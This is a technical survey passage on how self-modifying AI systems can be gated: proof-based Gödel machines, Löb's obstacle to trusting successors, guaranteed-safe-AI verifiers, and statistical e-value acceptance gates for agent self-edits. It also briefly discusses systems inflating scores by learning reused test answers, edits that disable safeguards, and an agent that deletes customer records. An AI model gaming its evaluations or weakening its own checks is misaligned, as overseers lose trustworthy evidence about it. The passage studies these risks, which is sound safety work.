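METR's tests, like any tests, measure a version that already exists. A stricter policy is to require proof that a change will be an improvement before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, describes a theoretical program that follows this policy. The program may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, but the design is still worth studying because Schmidhuber lists what such a proof has to assume.

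### How the machine decides to rewrite itself

The machine's software, *p*, starts with two parts that run side by side. A problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. A proof searcher looks for a better version of *p*.

"Better" means higher utility. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present time step *t* until the end of its life at step *T*:

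u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

The expectation depends on the current contents of the machine's memory and the state of its environment. Searching for proofs takes time the machine could use to earn rewards, so the function already accounts for the rewards lost to the search.

The searcher reasons from a set of axioms, *A*, that the designer writes into *p*. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory. Others give the memory's initial contents, including *p* itself. (The axioms can describe the program that contains them because a program can include a routine that prints its own text.) Further axioms state what earns a reward, what resources each action uses, how the environment may respond, and what the utility function is. The rest are standard rules of arithmetic and probability. The environment axioms may state only that the environment follows some unknown probability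 distribution from a given set.

A rewrite then happens in three steps.

1. The searcher runs many small programs called proof techniques. Each can write a candidate replacement for *p* and build a proof line by line, using only axioms, rules of inference and recorded observations of the machine's memory.
2. When a technique calls for a check, a short routine examines the last line of the proof. That line must state that switching to the candidate at a particular time step gives higher utility than continuing to run *p*.
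3. If that time step is still in the future, the machine waits for it and then hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite all of *p*, including the searcher and the axioms.

A candidate may even replace the utility function, but only if the replacement is an improvement according to the old function. The machine could end its own self-improvement in some environments. If pressing a lever forever earned the highest reward, it might prove that it should delete its proof searcher to free more time for pressing.

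### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's central theorem explicitly assumes that the utility function can be written formally and that the axioms are consistent (they do not lead to a contradiction). Under these assumptions, any rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", meaning that starting the new program now gives higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one later.

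The proof compares switching with continuing to run *p*, and continuing includes every rewrite that *p* would find in the future. If a better candidate were worth waiting for, continuing would have the higher utility, and the required statement would be false.

A valid proof also covers what happens after the switch, because the utility of switching depends on everything the new program will ever do, including its later rewrites. One proof would therefore settle all three claims that Pu and colleagues separate: that this change is good, that its benefits last in later versions, and that the new updater is better than the old one.

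The guarantee applies only to rewrites the machine has proved beneficial, and it may never find one. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will miss some improvements, either because they have no proof from the given axioms or because the proof is too long to find in the time available.

Consistency is also weaker than what the argument needs. A consistent set of axioms can still be false about the real machine. If the hardware axioms omit a way in which memory can fail, the machine may correctly derive that a rewrite is beneficial and then be damaged by it. Schmidhuber acknowledges that all physical hardware is prone to error and suggests a variant in which each theorem holds only with a stated probability. (Statistical versions of the machine go further and accept test results in place of a proof.)

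Finding the proofs may take far too long. The initial searcher gives each proof technique *w* a probability P(w), which is lower for longer techniques, and divides its time among them in proportion to these probabilities. If a technique needs *f* steps to produce its proof, the whole search may take roughly f/P(w) steps. In a language of 64 instructions, a ten-instruction technique has a probability of 1 in 64¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸. Even if it needs only a thousand steps, the search could take about 10²¹ steps, or more than 30,000 years on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

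Schmidhuber calls this searcher optimal in a limited sense, because the factor of 10¹⁸ does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. He expects the machine to reduce this factor by rewriting the searcher, though it must first use the slow version to find a proof. He also points out that a proof need only show which option is better, without computing the utility of either. His example is a household agent that finds the fridge empty at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but a proof that it should leave now could be short. Designers could help by supplying useful theorems as extra axioms, though Schmidhuber leaves open which ones.

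### Löb's theorem and successors that reason the same way

A faster proof searcher would be an especially valuable rewrite, because every later improvement would arrive sooner, but it is also especially hard to justify. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in 2013 in their work on tiling agents. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a set of properties as one that "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so that they repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor.

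Take a controller that operates the valves of a chemical plant. It opens a valve only if it can prove that doing so is safe. Its proofs use a theory *T*, which contains arithmetic and a description of the plant. The engineers have written a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory but finds proofs faster. Installing the successor is itself an action, so the controller has to prove in *T* that it is safe. The proof would go like this:

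1. The successor's code shows that it will take an action only if *T* proves the action safe.
2. If *T* proves an action safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

*T* cannot prove the second line in general, although it looks harmless. Löb's theorem states that *T* can prove "if *T* proves *p*, then *p*" only when *T* already proves *p*. The controller needs the second line for every action the successor might consider, including those *T* does not prove safe, and *T* cannot prove the line for those actions.

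The theorem follows from a better-known result by Gödel, that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *p*, then *p*". Then the larger theory made by adding "not *p*" to *T* proves that *T* does not prove *p*. This is the same as proving its own consistency, because *T* and "not *p*" contradict each other exactly when *T* proves *p*. By Gödel's result, the larger theory is therefore inconsistent, so *T* proves *p*.

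None of this is evidence that *T* is unreliable. An engineer who believes the axioms of *T* can reasonably accept the second line, even though the controller can't derive it from those axioms.

The Gödel machine has the same difficulty. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the machine cannot prove this itself. To show that a faster searcher raises utility, the machine would have to show that the new searcher's rewrites will be good, but it can show only that they will have been proved good in *A*. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the searcher, but this is probably harder than he implies. His answers to objections address other undecidability theorems but not Löb's. A machine with a finite life could avoid the problem by checking every proof that the new searcher would have time to find, but then it would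 be doing the new searcher's work itself.

If the successor is more capable, there is another reason an agent can't check each of its actions in advance. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions that are far more intelligent than it is. If the agent could predict exactly what its successor would do, it would already be as capable as the successor, so it has to reason more abstractly. An Alignment Forum article, also titled *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People could not predict the result move by move, but from the way Deep Blue searched through possible games, they could justifiably conclude that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively towards that goal. Löb's theorem blocks the most obvious way to formalize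 this kind of abstract argument.

### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

One solution is to give the successor a weaker theory. *T* can prove that a suitably weaker theory is reliable, so the controller could approve a successor that uses it. But that successor can approve only a successor whose theory is weaker still. If the engineers start with a stack of 100 theories, each able to prove the one below it reliable, the plant can replace its controller 99 times. Each replacement can also prove less than the one before, which works against the goal of improving the system.

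Another option is to change what the controller must prove. Instead of proving that the successor's actions will be safe, it could prove only that the successor will act on proofs in *T* and will build only successors with the same restriction. It may be able to prove this from the code alone. The drawback is that nothing inside the system justifies *T*, so people have to vouch for it, and no successor is ever allowed to adopt a better theory. This seems acceptable for a chemical plant, since engineers already rely on mathematics that they do not expect their equipment to justify. The restriction is more serious for a system meant to improve its own reasoning without limit.

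A third approach replaces proof with probability. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch some results on that basis. Their agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in.

In the simplest version, the agent chooses its response to every possible situation at once. Demski and colleagues assume that its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. Any plan that involves self-modification then has a counterpart without it that produces the same behaviour and payoff, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has already worked out every decision doesn't need to rely on a later version of itself.

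A more realistic agent makes one decision at a time, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. For example, an agent might have to press a red or green button twice, forgetting its first choice before making the second. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it will press red because that has the higher expected payoff, even though pressing green twice would earn more. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. The theorem for this version therefore assumes that such problems do not arise, which Demski and colleagues themselves call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

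They then replace it with narrower assumptions. One is that each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one situation and cannot force any further self-modification. Retraining a neural network changes its responses to a vast number of situations at once, so the assumption excludes the most common kind of update. The results also cover only what an agent prefers to do, so they offer no protection against an agent that damages one of its own safeguards by mistake.

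### Why Rice's theorem is less of a problem

People who doubt that anyone can prove programs safe often cite Rice's theorem of 1953. It covers properties of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as never outputting a number above 40. For any such property, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent proofs about programs that people have written to be provable. For example, a valve controller might end with an instruction that replaces any requested opening above 40% with 40%. If the valve takes commands only from that instruction, it will never open more than 40%, and the proof takes one line however complicated the rest of the code is.

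An acceptance gate does not have to decide every case. It can reject any change that comes without a valid proof, and checking an existing proof is a mechanical task that always finishes. This rule will also reject some good changes. Schmidhuber gives much the same answer for the Gödel machine, which ignores any improvement it cannot prove. He adds that Rice's theorem deals with functions over infinite domains, while only a limited number of events occur in a real machine's lifetime.

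Simpler code does not solve the problem with Löb's theorem in the same way. Even if the successor in the chemical plant had very short and clear code, the controller could not complete its proof, because the successor's actions depend on what *T* proves.

### Language models as authors of proofs

In 2003, proving things about large programs took experts a great deal of work. Language models may reduce that work, and nobody has to trust the model that writes a proof if a small, reliable program checks it. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies this idea to changes in a running system. A person, a search procedure or a language model proposes a change together with a proof, and the change takes effect only if the proof passes. The trusted part is the kernel of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs step by step.

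Amin's main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rules can change while it is running. In its notation, (+ 1 2) means 1 plus 2 and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) would normally be an error, since 2 is not an operation. One proposed change makes a number in the first position multiply the numbers after it, so (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate accepts this change because the proof shows it is a conservative extension, meaning that whatever worked before still gives the same result. Another proposed change would double every numerical answer, making (+ 1 2) give 6, so no such proof exists and the gate rejects it.

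The gate's rule for accepting changes can also change, but only through another gate one level up. The Lean kernel stays in place throughout. In effect, this fixes the theory and lets everything else vary, so the system doesn't have to prove that its own logic is reliable.

However, a conservative extension is guaranteed only to preserve what already worked, so its new behaviour could still be useless or harmful. The requirement also suits an interpreter much better than a neural network. Retraining a language model changes its answers to many questions, including some it used to get right, so almost no training run would qualify. Amin demonstrates that the gate works on this example but doesn't report how often a language model can supply the proofs the gate requires.

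### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using three components to verify an AI's effects on the world rather than how it reasons. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

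One of their examples is an AI that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins and to accept those that could benefit human health. The world model relates a molecule's structure to the diseases it can cause. For each sequence, the AI must verify that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit.

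Each component can be more or less rigorous. Verifiers range from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for a person to read and check. Ordinary testing is near the bottom. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. These levels require, at a minimum, knowing how much of the system's possible behaviour the verifier has not yet covered.

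This arrangement suits a system that changes, because the verifier can check an output regardless of how the AI produced it. The developer can therefore replace the AI without proving its successor safe as a whole. Bloomfield and Rushby's simple guards offer the same advantage, but here the guard would have a proof for every output it lets through. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect most of the work to come once, in writing the specification and building the verification tools, after which each new AI system would take much less work to verify. That would shorten assessments like the 16-week one that makes the AIWS rating so hard to renew.

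A safety proof depends on its specification and world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the main objections to both. The first is that harm is hard to specify. A specification that forbids a chatbot to give harmful advice would need a definition of harm, and people disagree about borderline cases. Whether advice is harmful also depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A developer could forbid only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can yet read beliefs reliably from such a model. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it. Learning the definition from human choices does not solve the problem, because even unlimited data usually fits several accounts of what people value.

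Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI could help to write and criticise specifications. The first point is fair, but it does not make a proof based on a poor definition of harm more useful. Their better reply is that engineers can often specify safety for a whole system even when they cannot specify it for the parts. For example, correct recognition of a pedestrian is very hard to define, but a self-driving car's specification can require that the car does not hit pedestrians. They also list narrower goals that need no general definition of harm, such as building a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens.

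The other objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. In response, Dalrymple and colleagues propose to include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a plan of 1,000 steps and an ε of one in a thousand, this comes to only 37%. Raising it to 99.9% would require an ε of about one in a million. The formula supports another of their suggestions, to approve a system for a limited period and move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again, because a shorter period means a smaller *n*.

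Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This inference seems weak, because an attacker needs to understand only one route that works, while a verifier needs a model that covers every route to harm. They report that attackers have already broken into formally verified software by exploiting physical properties of the hardware it ran on. For human behaviour, they suggest including a list of possible reactions in the model and requiring the verifier to prove safety for each. But if the list includes everything that people might do, few useful actions will pass.

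Dalrymple and colleagues' last reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and in a world model these are at least written down. This is true, and it lets regulators challenge specific assumptions. Tests depend on fewer written assumptions, though, because a car on a real road meets real pedestrians whether or not anyone has modelled them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using proofs alongside tests, and they expect the narrow applications to succeed even if the general programme does not.

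### Faster search behind a fixed verifier

A system can improve under a reliable, unchanging verifier, but the verifier limits the kind of improvement that is possible. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, demonstrates this with a program-repair agent simple enough to examine exhaustively. The agent is an ordinary search procedure with no neural network.

The programs it repairs take four or eight inputs, each either 0 or 1, and combine them in pairs until one answer remains. Each step is an AND (which gives 1 if both its inputs are 1), an OR (1 if at least one is) or an XOR (1 if exactly one is). At first every step is an AND. A task specifies the right answer for every possible input, and the agent has to change the steps until the program matches. It may change only the steps it has permission to change. A verifier checks each attempt against the complete list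 of answers.

Lu compared a blind search with a guided one. In the blind search, the agent submitted candidates in a fixed order until the verifier accepted one. In the guided search, the verifier returned an input on which the rejected candidate was wrong, and the agent skipped later candidates that would fail on any input already returned. Lu ran each solvable task under 16 different orders, for a total of 36,864 paired runs.

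| Inputs | Steps the agent may change | Tasks it can solve | Mean verifier calls, blind | Mean verifier calls, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 2.94 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 14 | 4.27 |
| 8 | 4 | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
| 8 | 7 | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

In the largest case, feedback reduced the number of calls about a hundredfold. It did not add a single task to the 2,187 that the agent could solve. Lu proves that this must be so, since true counterexamples never eliminate a correct candidate, and both searches therefore end at the same program. (The saving applies only to verifier calls. The guided agent still examines the skipped candidates itself, so its total computing time need not fall in proportion.)

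Only a change in permissions widened the range of tasks the agent could solve. With four inputs and the original permissions, the agent may change the two steps that combine the inputs in pairs, but the final step must remain an AND. No program within these permissions can solve a task that requires the answer 1 whenever both inputs in either pair are 1. On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, the second pair gives 0 whether its step is AND, OR or XOR, so the final AND gives 0 when the right answer is 1. The task becomes easy once the agent may change the final step to an OR.

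An agent's test score can rise without any change in its permissions. In the largest case, the guided agent never needed more than 35 calls, so on a test that allowed 35 calls per task it would score 100%, while the blind agent would score 1.6%. An assessor could confirm by inspection that both agents had the same permissions and the same verifier. An assessor who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that the agent had gained a new ability and that someone must have widened its permissions.

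A fixed verifier and fixed permissions limit what a self-improving system can do, no matter how good it becomes at searching. This limit is more dependable than a time horizon because it does not rely on measuring the system's ability. But risk can still change greatly within the limit. Better search may find a harmful result that the permissions always allowed but that previously took too many attempts to find. The limit therefore protects people only if every result it allows is acceptable.

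Lu's verifier made no mistakes, which is possible when a task comes with a complete list of right answers. Lu shows that repeating the check can help when a verifier sometimes errs. If the chance of a wrong verdict is at most one third for every submission, a majority vote of *N* independent checks is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), so 125 checks bring the error below 0.1%. But a language model that judges another model's work may make the same mistake each time, so its checks may not be independent, and Lu warns that agreement among them does not show that they are correct.

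## Testing each change against a fixed error budget

Most changes to a learning system come without proof that they will improve it. Nobody can prove that a new prompt will make a language model better at arithmetic, for example, so developers try it on test questions and keep it if the score rises. A statistical acceptance gate also uses tests, but it accepts a change only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the chance of a mistake below a chosen limit.

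### Why a higher score is weak evidence

Suppose a self-improving system proposes 100 changes, none of which helps. The gate tests each one at the 5% level, so each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that the gate accepts at least one change is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. On average it accepts five, and the system builds its later changes on them.

Many self-improving agents use no significance test and keep any change that raises their score on a small set of questions. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026), an independent researcher, measured the effects of this greedy rule on small Qwen language models solving school mathematics problems. In each round, another model proposed one edit to the agent's prompt, and the agent kept the edit if the score rose on a fixed set of 40 problems. ZayxShawn then checked the accepted edits on 120 other problems.

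In one set of runs, the agents' answers varied randomly between attempts and no large improvement was available. The greedy rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of them brought no gain on the separate problems. The smallest agent ended 4.9 percentage points worse than it began. The larger agents showed no clear loss, so their main problem was the many useless edits.

### E-values and Ville's inequality

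PACE replaces the greedy rule with a betting test. The gate runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores every problem that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with 1 unit of money and bets half of what it has on the new version for each remaining problem. Its money is multiplied by 1.5 when only the new version is right and by 0.5 when only the old version is right. If the new version is no better, it has at most a 50% chance of winning each bet. The average multiplier is then at most (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so the money should not grow on average. Large growth is therefore evidence for the change.

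The gate's money is an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 when the change is worthless. For a worthless change and any limit α between 0 and 1, Ville's inequality states that

P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

A gambler who starts a fair game with one coin therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20. An ordinary significance test assumes that the number of trials was fixed in advance, so a tester who checks after every trial and stops at the first favourable result will make mistakes more than 5% of the time. Ville's inequality allows for repeated checks, so the gate can test the result after each problem and accept the change as soon as its money reaches 20.

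At PACE's stakes, a change passes after eight wins in a row, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. One loss raises the requirement to ten wins. With 40 test problems, a change must therefore fix at least eight, a fifth of the set, even if it breaks none.

ZayxShawn tested this by planting a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it raised the score by more than 50 points. PACE accepted only that removal in each run. The greedy rule accepted about three edits per run, and 30 to 42% of them brought no gain. With a milder instruction that lowered the score by about 18 points, the greedy rule recovered all 18 on average and PACE only 14. A conventional paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE on the large improvement, so the main benefit of betting was being able to stop early.

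PACE limits the chance of a mistake for each change, not for the whole run, so testing a hundred worthless changes could still produce up to five mistakes on average.

### Dividing a budget among changes

An error budget limits the total probability of ever accepting a worthless change. The gate gives each change a share of the budget, and the chance of at least one mistake cannot exceed the sum of the shares, whether or not the tests are independent. One way to divide a budget of 0.05 is to give the *k*-th change

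αₖ = 0.05 / (k(k + 1))

The shares never add up to more than 0.05, however many changes there are, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and the intermediate terms cancel in the sum. The *k*-th change then needs an e-value of at least 20k(k + 1).

| Change | Share of the budget | E-value needed | Wins in a row at PACE's stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 40 | 10 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 19 |
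| 100th | 0.000005 | 202,000 | 31 |

The required e-value grows about 5,000-fold between the first and the hundredth change, but the number of wins needed to reach it only triples, because each win multiplies the e-value. A change that wins nearly every comparison can therefore still pass late in the system's life, but one that wins only slightly more than half is much less likely to.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

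Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, designed a gate with such a lifetime budget. Their Statistical Gödel Machine accepts statistical evidence in place of a proof. A proposer suggests a change, and an evaluation program runs the old and new versions in pairs that share the same random seed. The gate then computes an e-value or a lower bound on the improvement. One of its bounds comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For *n* independent differences that lie between *a* and *b* and have an average of *m*, the bound is

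m − (b − a) √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

The gate accepts the change if this number is above zero.

The original spending schedule divides the total error budget δ over *B* rounds, giving round *t* a share of δ/(t·H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/B. This wastes budget on rounds where a quick screening test has already rejected the proposal. Wu and colleagues therefore introduced confirm-triggered harmonic spending, which counts only the proposals that reach a full confirmation test.

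To compare the schedules, they added 4 percentage points to each proposal's accuracy at confirmation. Under the new schedule, the gate accepted an improvement at the first confirmation, in round 1. The old schedule's first confirmation came in round 3, when the share was only a third as large, and the gate accepted nothing. Part of this difference is luck, because the two runs confirmed proposals in different rounds. A 2026 revision of the paper states that the new schedule has "no universal power advantage".

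In a test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the gate accepted one of ten changes to an image classifier's training settings. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 61.6% over 30 seeds. On a harder collection, ImageNet-100, one change gained 2.9 points in a screening test with four seeds but lost 4.0 points in longer training with twelve seeds. The greedy rule would have kept that change after screening.

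These results are less secure than they look. Hoeffding's bound depends on the largest possible difference, and two accuracies can differ by up to 100 points in either direction. With that range, 30 pairs and the whole 10% budget, the average gain would have to exceed 39 points to pass, about seven times the gain on CIFAR-100. The gate must therefore use a much narrower assumed range. In a simulated moon-landing game, the gate used 600 points as the largest possible difference, but the observed gains reached 1,345. The 2026 revision reports lower bounds below zero for the game's raw scores and no longer counts an earlier gain on the CIFAR-10 image collection as certified.

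The 2025 algorithm also carried the gate's money from one change to the next. Suppose the threshold is 20 and a good change raises the money to 30. If the next change is worthless, the gate can lose a few small bets on it, still have more than 20, and pass it. Ville's inequality does not prevent this because the bets on the good change were not a fair game. The revision resets the money to 1 before each test.

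The revision also contains simulations that measure the downside of a lifetime budget. Wu and colleagues compared a gate that tested each change at the 5% level with one that had a 5% error budget for the whole run. They simulated 2,000 runs per setting, each with 40 rounds and proposals that mixed strong gains, small gains, changes with no effect and harmful changes. A strong gain of 0.10 means the new version wins 55% of comparisons.

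| Size of strong gains | Gate | Runs with a worthless or harmful change accepted | Useful changes accepted per run | Final improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% per change | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | 5% per lifetime | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 5% per change | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.121 |
| 0.10 | 5% per lifetime | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.031 |

The lifetime budget reduced improvement only slightly when gains were large, but by about three-quarters when they were small. It also had few mistakes to prevent. Each run contained about 22 worthless or harmful proposals, so a full 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one would have led to a mistake in about two-thirds of runs. The per-change gate wrongly accepted a change in only 4% of runs, because a quick screen removed most worthless proposals and the e-value test was stricter than its nominal level. Nearly all the changes it wrongly accepted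 had no effect.

Wu and colleagues calculated how the chance of accepting a small but real gain falls as the budget shrinks. They used the αₖ formula above, a gain of 0.10, and at most 512 comparisons per test. The gate accepts such a change 24% of the time at the first confirmation, 4.6% at the tenth, and 1.0% at the fortieth. Even the best possible test would accept it only 14.6% of the time at the tenth confirmation.

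They also proved that in this kind of simulation, with a fixed cap on comparisons, the gate will eventually stop accepting changes, even if the proposals remain good. The proof gives no useful estimate of when. A developer could allow increasingly many comparisons for later changes, or grant a new error budget, but a new budget would give up the original lifetime guarantee.

### Limiting the share of mistakes instead

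Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, argue that lifetime error budgets reject too many useful changes. Their less strict gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the system worse by at least a chosen tolerance. Each acceptance makes the next test easier to pass, because one more mistake would be a smaller share of all accepted changes. After nine acceptances, the same amount of budget allows a significance level ten times as high, up to a cap.

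A language model helps decide how much of the error budget to allocate to each proposal. It cannot base this decision on the test results, because TRUST sets the level before the test begins.

Gao and colleagues compared gates on question-answering and programming tasks. On average, 45.59% of the changes accepted under the greedy rule brought no improvement, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the statistical gates, at 24.84 points.

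Wu and colleagues prefer the stricter limit because an accepted change stays in the system, so a single harmful one can do permanent damage. They also warn that small tolerated losses can accumulate. With a tolerance of 1 point, 50 changes that each lower performance by 0.9 points would lower it by 45 points in total, and none would count as a mistake. Losses did not accumulate this way in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the largest decline under TRUST averaged only 0.047 points. Gao and colleagues' approach seems reasonable for prompts that a developer can easily restore, but much less so for a change that could disable a safeguard.

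### SEA: a gate inside a coding agent

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds the statistical gate into a larger system called SEA. Its base language model is frozen. One editable layer chooses among short strategy instructions to add to the prompt. Another editable layer, the harness, contains the system prompt, tools, memory and limits on the number of steps. Controllers outside the agent propose and judge changes to these layers.

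Each round produces a certificate that records the decision, the measurements behind it and the error budget spent. Possible decisions include accepting the change, rejecting it, and "no solution found", which keeps the old version. An auditor can use the log of certificates to trace how the agent reached its present form. The base model is frozen, so the auditor has to examine only the editable layers after a change.

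Sengupta, who works at JPMorgan Chase, also changed the spending schedule because the Statistical Gödel Machine's original one requires a known number of rounds. In SEA, the *k*-th confirmation receives

αₖ = δ / (Z k ln²(k + 1)), with Z ≈ 3.39

The constant 3.39 makes the shares add up to exactly δ. Sengupta points out that 2, which seems the natural choice, would use 1.69 times the budget and silently invalidate the guarantee.

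SEA's main test used 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. With SEA's mechanisms switched on, the model GLM 5.2 solved 28 tasks instead of 24, and a GPT model solved 34 instead of 29. These were single runs, so part of the gain may be luck. Even if neither model lost a task it had solved before, PACE's betting rule would give e-values of only about 5 and 8, well short of the required 20.

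The results also do not test the statistical gate on harness edits. Sengupta left it out of the live coding runs because it took too long. The gate has to run the old and new harnesses on the same tasks, and each attempt is a full session of reading code, editing it and running tests. The gains came from the rest of the system, including a search guided by tests the model wrote.

SEA did reject one plausible repair to the harness after a simpler check. Many of the agent's edits had failed to apply, apparently because the model had copied formatting marks along with the code. SEA tried removing the marks in 34 recorded failures, and this fixed none of them.

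### What the average score leaves out

An e-value supports only the claim that a change improves the measured score on the kind of tasks the test samples. Pu and colleagues report that acceptance scores can rise while correctness under an outside measure falls.

Reusing test questions can cause this. Wu and colleagues prove that a gate can safely reuse a fixed pool of questions if it draws a new random sample after the proposer has finalised each change. But the guarantee covers only the average score over that pool, which a system can improve by gradually learning the answers without getting better at new questions. TRUST applies a stricter threshold to questions that have appeared before, but its guarantee holds only if reuse inflates scores by no more than the developer's chosen correction. New questions would avoid the problem, though ZayxShawn notes that an autonomous agent rarely has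 a steady supply of them with known answers.

A test can also miss damage to abilities that the system already had. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that propose changes in response to their failures. If *Z* is the agent's failure rate, they split the effect of a change into two parts:

total change = contribution from failed tasks + (1 − Z) × average change on successful tasks

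Suppose an agent fails on 20% of its users' tasks, and a change fixes half of these failures. The fixes add 10 percentage points to the agent's overall success rate. But the change still lowers the overall rate if it breaks more than one in eight of the tasks that used to work, which make up the other 80%. A test set containing only past failures would show success rising from 0 to 50% and would miss the newly broken tasks.

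Cai and colleagues' gate therefore measures both parts on a sample of user tasks. It accepts a change only if the contribution from failed tasks exceeds the largest loss it allows elsewhere plus the measurement error. This creates a score ceiling above which no change can pass. For example, an agent that scores 96% can gain at most 4 points, so no change can pass if the allowed loss and the error add up to 5 points. The ceiling rises if the gate measures each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst, but smaller gains can take more test runs to confirm.

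A change can also pass the gate without helping the system improve later. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which an update raises the current score but leaves the agent unable to generate another acceptable change. A proof-based Gödel machine would count the loss of future improvements against the update.

### Systems that influence their own test data

A deployed system can also change the mix of tasks people judge it on. Suppose a customer-service agent answers 90% of easy questions correctly and 50% of hard ones. If 80% of questions are easy, its overall score is 82%. An update raises both success rates by 2 points, so it scores 84% on the old mix of questions. But customers notice the improvement and bring more difficult problems, until half the questions are hard. The score then falls to 72%, although the agent is better at both kinds. Conversely, if customers with hard problems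 stop using the service, the score rises even if the answers don't improve.

Researchers call this effect performative prediction. Sengupta draws on a 2020 result by Perdomo and colleagues, which shows that repeated retraining settles at a stable point if each update shifts the data only slightly, under certain conditions on the loss function. SEA's gate on harness edits includes a correction for the effect:

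corrected gain = lower bound on the measured gain − ε × distance between the two sets of scores

Here ε measures how strongly a change in the system alters the data. The correction seems poorly suited to the customer-service example because SEA runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. The distance therefore measures how far the scores moved, not how customers will later change their questions. If an edit raised every score by the same amount, a larger improvement would bring a larger penalty, even if no customer ever reacted.

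Sengupta acknowledges that the correction needs a reliable limit on ε and that nobody has proved the whole system safe when it proposes its own changes and affects its own data. He replies that breaking a theorem's assumptions removes the guarantee but does not make its conclusion false. He is right, but an assessor who relied on the theorem would then need other evidence, such as results from after deployment. Cai and colleagues are more cautious about user tasks that drift. They subtract the accumulated drift from the guaranteed gain, which can leave no guarantee.

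### Rare catastrophes

An average score can improve even when the worst outcome becomes more likely. Suppose an update raises an agent's success rate from 80% to 83% but makes it delete a customer's records once in 10,000 tasks. If a deletion counts as an ordinary failure, it lowers the average by only 0.01 percentage points, so accepting the update is not a statistical error. In 512 trials, the chance of seeing at least one deletion is about 5%. By the 3/*n* rule, each new version would need about 30,000 trials without a deletion to support an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the deletion rate.

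Developers could penalize deletions much more heavily, but they would then need many more trials. If the penalty for a deletion were 1,000 times the penalty for an ordinary failure, the range of possible scores would grow about a thousandfold. Confirming the same average gain with Hoeffding's bound would then take about a million times as many trials, because the number of trials grows with the square of the range.

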